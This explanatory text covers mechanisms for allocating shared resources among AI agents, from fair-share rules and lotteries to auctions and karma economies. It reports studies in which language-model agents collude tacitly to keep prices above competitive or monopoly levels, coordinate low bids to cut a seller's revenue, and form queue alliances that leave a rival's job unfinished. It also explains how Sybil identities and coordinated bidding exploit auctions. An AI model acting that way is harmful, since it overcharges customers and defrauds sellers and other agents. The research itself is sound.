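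Max-min fairness is strategy-proof, but a principal can still gain by splitting its work among several agents. In the example with 20 units, the principal who needs 14 gets 8 with one agent. If it uses two agents that ask for 7 each, it gets 10.7. With four agents it gets 13.3, and the other two principals get 3.3 each. Proportional shares are easy to exploit by exaggerating, but they don't have this flaw, since two requests for 7 receive the same total as one for 14.

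Lotteries are also vulnerable. If A's principal enters two agents in the draw for the two ten-hour places, and no principal can win more than one place, that principal's chance of winning a place rises from 2/3 to 5/6, while the chances of B and C each fall to 7/12.

In a *Sybil attack*, one party poses as several. *Identity Amortization* (2026) cites John Douceur's result that a distributed system generally can't prevent such attacks without a central authority. AI agents make these attacks easier, because a program can create thousands of identities at almost no cost, as *Deliberative Curation* (2026) points out. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, according to Reid and colleagues. Many may have had honest reasons for running several agents, but giving every agent an equal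 share would still have favoured them.

If the scheduler counts principals instead, it has to limit each agent based on the combined use of all its principal's agents. To tell principals apart, some systems try to verify that each account belongs to a different person, but this doesn't settle how much a company should get. One share would be very little for a firm with 500 employees, while one share per employee would give it a reason to register people who don't need the resource. Weighted max-min fairness can give a company any number of shares, but somebody has to choose the weights.

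*Deliberative Curation* suggests limiting how fast anyone can create identities, watching for suspicious patterns and making registration costly. In the 20-unit example, the second agent brings its principal 2.7 extra units, and the third and fourth bring 1.3 each. A registration cost worth more than 2.7 units per extra agent would therefore make splitting unprofitable, but it would also fall on principals that need several agents for honest reasons.

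## Allocating by price

Charging for the resource itself removes the incentive to split work among several agents. If every hour on a machine costs the same, two agents that buy seven hours each pay as much as one agent that buys fourteen, so the machine's operator doesn't need to know which agents belong to whom. A well-chosen price also gives an agent a reason to consider the burden its use places on others.

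### Charging for delay

In the earlier example, every agent used the shared server and waited an hour, as long as a job would have taken on the agent's own machine. If half had used their own machines instead, the average wait would have been 45 minutes.

Suppose an hour's delay costs each principal $10. When half the agents are on the server, one more user delays each of the others there very slightly, and those delays add up to half an hour, or $5. If the operator charges a $5 fee, each principal loses $10 either way, from an hour's delay on the agent's own machine or from half an hour's delay plus the fee on the server. Nobody gains by switching, so the best split is now an equilibrium.

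The agents are no better off than before, because each also lost $10 when the server was full. The operator gets the whole benefit, collecting an average of $2.50 per agent. If it shares this money equally among all the agents, each loses only $7.50.

To set the right fee, the operator had to know what an hour was worth to the agents. An auction can get this information from the agents.

### Second-price auctions and the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule

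In a *second-price auction*, agents submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The economist William Vickrey showed in 1961 that an agent can do no better than bid what the item is worth to it. Its bid affects whether it wins, but not what it pays if it does. An agent that values an item at $9 and bids $7 gets the same result as if it had bid $9, unless the highest rival bid is between $7 and $9. In that case it loses an item it could have had for less than $9. Bidding $11 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between $9 and $11, and then the agent pays more than the item is worth to it.

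The same idea works for A, B and C, whose ten-hour jobs compete for two ten-hour slots. Suppose the jobs are worth $9, $6 and $4 to their principals. A and B win, and each pays $4, the highest losing bid.

Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended Vickrey's idea in the early 1970s. Under the resulting *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule*, the operator chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value. Each agent then pays the amount by which its presence reduces the other agents' total value.

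| Agent | Value of its job | Others' total if it were absent | Others' total when it is present | Payment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $9 | $10 | $6 | $4 | $5 |
| B | $6 | $13 | $9 | $4 | $2 |
| C | $4 | $15 | $15 | $0 | $0 |

If *a*\* is the chosen allocation and both sums run over the agents other than *i*, agent *i* pays

*p*ᵢ = maxₐ Σⱼ *v*ⱼ(*a*) − Σⱼ *v*ⱼ(*a*\*).

The agent's gain is its own value for *a*\* minus this payment, which equals the total value of *a*\* to everyone minus the payment's first term. The agent can't influence that term, so it gains most when the operator chooses the allocation with the highest true total, which the operator does if the agent reports honestly. A similar argument applies to the partial allocation mechanism in the previous section, with a product of values instead of a sum and discarded capacity instead of payments.

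Scarcity still leaves one job undone, but the auction ensures that it is the least valuable one. A lottery would produce $12.67 on average instead of $15. However, the agents keep only $7 of the $15 after paying, so as a group they would prefer the lottery unless they get enough of the money back.

If the operator returned the $8 in equal shares, A would end up with $7.67, B with $4.67 and C with $2.67. A and B would do better than in a lottery, and C would do equally well. But C could then gain by overbidding to raise the price, which is the problem behind Green and Laffont's theorem. Martin Bailey and Ruggiero Cavallo proposed a refund that no agent can increase by changing its own bid. Each of *n* agents receives 1/*n* of what the auction would have collected without that agent. With three agents, this returns nothing, because removing any one of them leaves two agents for two slots and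 the price falls to zero. With a fourth agent whose job is worth $3, it returns $6.50 of the $8.

### How well language models bid

An agent does best in a second-price auction by bidding what the slot is worth to it, but it may not recognise this. If B bids $3.90 to leave itself a profit margin, C wins the slot. B loses the $2 it would have gained, and the total value of the completed jobs falls from $15 to $13.

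In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), Zhu, Shah and Parkes found that some older language models bid below their value even when winners don't pay their own bid. They ran auctions with three bidders whose values ranged from $0 to $49. On average, Claude 3.5 Haiku bid $0.50 below its value, Gemini 2.0 Flash $1.60, GPT-4o $3.30 and Gemma 3 27B $5.30. GPT-4o bid between 82% and 88% of its value whether winners paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid. Bidding below value makes sense when winners pay what they bid, and GPT-4o seems to have used the same strategy in the other auctions.

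An ascending auction greatly reduced the errors. The price rose in steps, and at each step an agent decided only whether to stay in. Gemma's average shortfall fell to $0.30 and GPT-4o's to $0.50, although the rules for who wins and what they pay were the same.

Extra reasoning sometimes made the bids worse. Across the four models, listing the possible outcomes in the prompt reduced the average error from $3.20 to $1.29. Asking the agents to think about what their opponents would do increased it from $3.16 to $3.93, and telling them to be risk-averse increased it to $4.71. Principals who give an agent a cautious personality may therefore lose auctions they should have won.

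Zhu and colleagues chose models that still made mistakes, and note that more capable models already bid close to what an item is worth to them. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) likewise found that GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly as theory recommends. People tend to bid too much in second-price auctions, so bidding mistakes aren't specific to AI agents.

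The rule for ending an auction can also affect when agents bid. In a simulated online marketplace, Shah and colleagues found that when the auction had a fixed end, agents placed 63% of the decisive bids in the last period, compared with 7% when a late bid extended the auction. The extension gives rivals time to respond, so speed is less of an advantage than in a queue.

### Bidding on packages

An agent often needs several resources together, such as a GPU and a file lock. If it bids for them separately, it may pay for one and fail to get the other. A *combinatorial auction* lets agents bid on packages instead.

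Suppose D has a twenty-hour job worth $10 that needs both slots, while E and F have jobs worth $7 and $6 that need one slot each. E and F win because their jobs are worth $13 together. Under the VCG rule, each winner pays the amount by which its presence reduces the value the other agents get. Without E, the others would get $10, and with E they get $6, so E pays $4. F pays $3, which is $10 minus $7. The operator collects $7 in total, although D was willing to pay $10.

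This auction is also vulnerable to principals that use several agents. Suppose one principal, who values the two slots together at $8, takes the place of E and F. If it bid honestly, it would lose to D. But if it enters two agents that each bid $10 for one slot, both win. Neither pays anything, because the other bidders' winning bids total $10 whether or not it takes part. D gets nothing, even though its job was worth more. Two separate principals could do the same by agreement. Per-hour prices prevent this, but they don't let an agent express its need for a complete package.

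Combinatorial auctions are also hard to compute. Thirty distinct resources can form more than a billion packages, so an agent can't list its value for each one. Even when agents bid on only a few packages, the operator has to find the set of non-overlapping bids with the highest total. This problem is *NP-hard*, which means no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. The VCG rule requires the operator to solve it again for each winner, leaving out that winner's bids.

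An approximate solution can remove the incentive to bid honestly. Suppose the operator saves time by accepting the largest bid first, then the next largest that still fits. It accepts D's $10 bid and has no room for E or F. Under the VCG formula, D then owes $13, the value the others would have received without D, which is $3 more than D's job is worth. Other payment rules can restore the incentive for some approximate methods, but the designer has to choose the payment rule and the algorithm together.

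If each agent can submit only one bid, for a fixed block of consecutive hours on one machine, an algorithm can quickly find the best combination of bids.

### The Kelly mechanism

When agents can use any amount of a resource, the operator can divide it by a much simpler rule, named after the mathematician Frank Kelly. Each agent pays the amount it bids, and its share of the resource equals its share of the total bid. If agent *i* bids *x*ᵢ, the bids total *X* and the capacity is *C*, the agent gets *Cx*ᵢ/*X* and everyone pays the same price per unit, *X*/*C*. The operator needs only one number from each agent, and a principal gains nothing by dividing its bid between two agents.

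*Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* (Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2018) restates Kelly's result that such a rule maximises total value if agents treat the price as fixed. A small user of a large network might reasonably do so, but an agent that takes a large share would notice that a higher bid raises the price of every unit it buys, and would bid less.

Suppose A and B are dividing twenty hours, and each hour is worth $3 to A and $1 to B. Giving every hour to A would produce the highest total value, $60. If each agent takes account of its effect on the price, the equilibrium bids are $11.25 and $3.75. A gets fifteen hours and B gets five, for a total value of $50. A doesn't buy the remaining hours because bidding more would also raise the price of the fifteen it already has.

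Ramesh Johari and John Tsitsiklis proved in 2004 that when capacity is fixed, selfish bidding preserves at least three-quarters of the highest possible total value. In the worst case, one agent values the whole resource at $1, and a great many small agents each value it at 50 cents. At equilibrium the large agent gets half and the small ones share the rest, so the total value is 50 + 25 = 75 cents. When the supply can grow at an increasing cost, Johari and colleagues show that the loss can reach about 34%.

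These guarantees hold only if an extra unit is never worth more to an agent than the one before it. All-or-nothing jobs, like those of A, B and C, don't meet this condition.

An agent's gain in this mechanism follows the same formula as in Tullock's contest, but its bid goes to the operator instead of being used up in a fight. Two agents that each value the whole resource at $100 would still spend a total of $50, but the operator could use that money to add capacity.

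### When bidders hold their bids down

The Kelly mechanism uses the same formula. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang ran it with agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which bid repeatedly for a shared resource. In the two-agent version, each agent valued the whole resource at 2. At equilibrium, each agent bids 0.5 and receives half the resource, for a net gain of 0.5.

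Agents told to maximise their gain in the current round moved to this equilibrium. Those told to maximise their total over several rounds changed their bids slowly, and the result depended on where they started. When the prompt didn't mention the number of rounds, behaviour was unstable.

Another prompt went further. The agents were told that they could all save money by lowering their bids together, that a low bid could serve as a signal, and that they should punish a rival that took advantage. In one run, the first agent cut its bid to 0.1 and the second to 0.2. The first agent's gain rose to about 0.57 even though its share had fallen to a third. It then kept its bid at 0.1, reasoning that both would gain 0.9 if the other agent also bid 0.1. Over three successive runs of ten rounds, the pair approached their best joint result.

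The prompt had described the strategy in detail, so this run provides little evidence about whether agents would discover it. It also isn't clear that the cooperation was desirable. With equal bids, each agent gets half the resource and its total value is 2, whether they bid 0.5 or 0.1. Lowering the bids only reduces the seller's revenue from 1 to 0.2. The paper's measure of social welfare leaves out that revenue, so it counts a transfer from the seller to the agents as a gain in social welfare.

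The researchers also tested a *Cournot game*, in which each agent chooses a quantity and its profit per unit falls as the total quantity rises. The profit per unit was 15 minus the total. Both agents started at the equilibrium quantity of 5 and earned 25 each. The first cut its quantity to 4 and then 3.75, and the second followed. By round five both were at 3.75 and earned about 28. When the researchers made one agent raise its quantity, the other retaliated by returning to 5, then went back to 3.75 after its rival cut back. In another run, an agent began to defect in round nine and pursued only its own profit in the last round, when there was no future cooperation left to protect.

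Larger groups could cooperate when each agent saw what every other agent had done, but not when agents saw only the total, even though the total was enough to calculate their own payoffs. An operator that wants competitive bids may therefore do better to publish less about individual bidders.

A second-price auction is vulnerable in a similar way. If C stays out of the auction for the two slots, A and B pay nothing instead of $8. They can share some of the saving with C, which would have lost anyway. Strategy-proofness protects the auction against lies by a single agent, but not against an agreement among several. A minimum price limits how much such a group can save, but it may leave slots unsold when demand is low.

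### When sellers keep prices high

Agents that sell a resource benefit from higher prices. They engage in *tacit collusion* when they keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement, because each expects the others to respond if it undercuts them.

Huang and colleagues tested this with three agents selling identical goods that cost each seller 10 per unit. In each of ten rounds, the sellers posted prices and could send one another short messages. The lowest price won the sale, and sellers that tied shared the profit. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices rose over the ten rounds or stayed at 15 or more.

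| Prompt | Collusive runs |
|---|---|
| Rules and the goal of maximising total profit | 1 of 5 |
| The same, with advice to value long-term returns | 0 of 5 |
| The same advice, with a patient, reward-seeking personality | 3 of 5 |

No prompt mentioned collusion or joint pricing, so the result shows that these agents can arrive at high prices without such an instruction. But five runs per prompt are too few to show that the personality caused the high prices, since even the difference between none and three runs out of five could be due to chance.

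A high price also isn't enough to prove collusion. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that collusion is defined by how sellers would react to a price cut. If one of two sellers cuts its price, the other has to respond with cuts that make the first seller's cut unprofitable. Otherwise, both may just have set their prices badly.

Economic theory predicts when the threat of such a response is enough. At a price of 15, three sellers share a profit of 5 per round. One that charges slightly less gets almost all of it once, after which competition may drive profits to zero. With a discount factor *γ*, keeping the price high is worthwhile if

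(5/3)/(1 − *γ*) ≥ 5, which simplifies to *γ* ≥ 2/3.

For *n* sellers the threshold is 1 − 1/*n*, so collusion should be harder to maintain with more sellers. The results in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) partly fit this pattern. Patient language-model sellers raised prices by 22% in pairs and 36% in groups of three, but only 11% in groups of four and 3% in groups of five. Impatient sellers priced competitively. Collusion also failed when language models faced agents that used *Q-learning*, a simple trial-and-error learning method, because the two kinds of agent couldn't interpret each other's prices.

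Sara Fish and colleagues found that language model pricing agents reached high prices without any instruction to collude, and that small changes to the prompt had large effects. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that the researchers also planted different plans in the agents' written reasoning to see how these affected prices. The results suggest that the agents avoided price cuts partly because they expected rivals to retaliate.

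*Sticky Collusion* (2026) used a more recent model, GPT-6-Luna, in five markets with two sellers each. The competitive price was $1.47, and a monopolist would have charged $1.93. In three markets, prices settled in a range around the monopoly price. They stayed there in all 30 of the periods that followed when both sellers remained, but in only nine of 30 after a new agent replaced one seller. The replacements didn't help customers, because the new agents started with prices above the monopoly level and ended the collusion by pushing prices even higher. In the other two markets, prices were above the monopoly level throughout. Sellers lose profit when they charge more than a monopolist would, so customers in these markets paid higher prices because of the agents' mistakes as well as their incentives.

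Better-performing agents may pose a greater risk of collusion. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), optimising agents' prompts for profit made collusion more stable, and the collusion carried over to markets with different demand. A principal could optimise prompts this way without intending to collude, because each change only has to increase profit.

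### An alliance that finished more jobs

Agents can also cooperate against a rival when they buy a resource at fixed prices, as in the GPU queue that Huang and colleagues built. Like A, B and C, its three agents each have a ten-hour job, here split into a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage. Twenty hours are available at $30 each, and later hours cost $150 each. An agent that has just finished a stage can use a "guarantee" to move one other agent to the front of the queue.

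The first agent used a guarantee in four of six trials and never chose the second agent, which was already next in line. In several trials it moved the third agent forward to make an ally, and the third usually did the same for it. When guarantees were free, these two tended to finish their jobs in the twenty cheap hours, and the second agent's job failed. A fee of $80 ended the alliance after one exchange, and the researchers recorded fewer cases of monopolisation.

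The fee looks less successful when judged by finished jobs. With free guarantees, two jobs finished, the most that the cheap hours allowed. With the fee, the first agent finished and the third completed only one stage. The four cheap hours left were too few for the second agent's six-hour stage, and that agent couldn't afford the later price. Without any guarantees, all three would have completed their first stages in eighteen hours, and none could have afforded to finish. The alliance was unfair to the second agent, but under the rules it was the only way to complete two jobs. A rule letting one agent run both stages in succession would have had the same result without an alliance, and a lottery could have decided fairly which two agents went first.

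### Wealth, need and equal budgets

Prices direct resources to the principals willing to pay the most, who may not need them the most. C's job might be worth only $4 because its principal is poor, while A's wealthy principal would hardly notice the loss of $9. Limited funds can also prevent an agent from bidding what a job is worth. If A's principal has only $3 to spend, the slots go to B and C, whose jobs are worth $10 together, instead of A and B, whose jobs are worth $15.

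*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving every user the same amount of an artificial currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power, datasets and high-priority slots. In one example, two assistants compete for the same holiday accommodation on the same dates. One gives way in return for currency, which it can spend on a request that matters more to its user.

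The proposal adapts the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea of dividing resources through an auction in which everyone has equal money. The result should pass Dworkin's *envy test*, meaning that nobody prefers another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. If everyone faces the same prices, a user who preferred somebody else's bundle could have bought it, since they started with the same budget.

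Bids show how much agents want something only if bidding means giving up another use of the currency. In a single auction for one slot, an agent has no reason to save tokens that will be worthless afterwards. Agents with 100 tokens each would all bid 100, and a random tie-break would decide the winner, as in a free lottery.

Repeated auctions provide such opportunities. In a *karma economy*, every user starts with the same number of tokens and spends them to compete for resources. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) sets out the rules, which repeat in each period:

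1. Users bid for the available resources, up to the number of tokens they hold.
2. The highest bidders for each resource receive it, up to its capacity.
3. The system collects payments from users and redistributes them, so the average number of tokens per user stays the same.

Under a karma system, an agent that gives way today can bid more tokens later. Suppose two agents share one slot a night. Each agent's job is urgent half the time, independently of the other's. An urgent job is worth $9 and an ordinary one $1. Assigning the slot by coin toss produces an average of $5 a night, while giving it to an urgent job whenever there is one produces an average of $7. Karma can bring the agents closer to $7 if they save their tokens for urgent jobs.

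People can bid reasonably well without calculating the best bids. Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, repeatedly paired human participants at random to bid karma tokens for a resource, and varied how urgently each needed it. Karma left almost everyone at least as well off as random allocation would have. Participants whose bids were on average within one token of the theoretical optimum gained most, but those who were three or four tokens off still gained.

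Equal budgets treat a hospital and a hobbyist alike, and they give no extra help to a user who needs an expensive resource to do what others can do cheaply. More capable agents may also bid more skilfully. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and add that people without agents would be left out unless another mechanism represented them. They also suggest identity checks to stop users from collecting many starting budgets.

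Wealth also regains its influence if users can buy the currency. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) describes karma that users can acquire only through exchanges within the allocation system. Tomašev and colleagues consider both non-transferable currencies and regulated exchange for ordinary money. Banning such exchange keeps rich users from buying priority, but it also prevents a user who rarely needs the resource from selling tokens to somebody who needs them more. Limiting the currency's links to the wider economy may also make a crash in a fast-moving market among agents less likely to spread.

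### Agent markets in 2026

Agents already trade in a few real markets. In June 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched a marketplace where agents can hire each other and settle payments on their own, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026).

Anthropic's *Project Deal* was a smaller test. Agents posted items for sale, made offers and closed deals in a Slack channel, without consulting the people they represented. Anthropic ran four independent versions of the market at once, but people exchanged goods based on only one of them. The agents negotiated individual deals, so the experiment is better evidence about bargaining than about the auctions described above.

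The most common price agents face is much simpler. Providers of language models usually charge by the *token*, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes (unrelated to the tokens in a karma economy). *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls these tokens the de facto currency of the AI economy. Weekly use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026.

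A fixed price per token charges a principal for the computing its agent uses, which discourages waste. But the same thousand requests cost as much when the servers are idle as at the busiest hour, when they delay others. He et al. list congestion-based pricing as a subject for research. With a fixed price, the provider still needs queues and rate limits when demand exceeds capacity.
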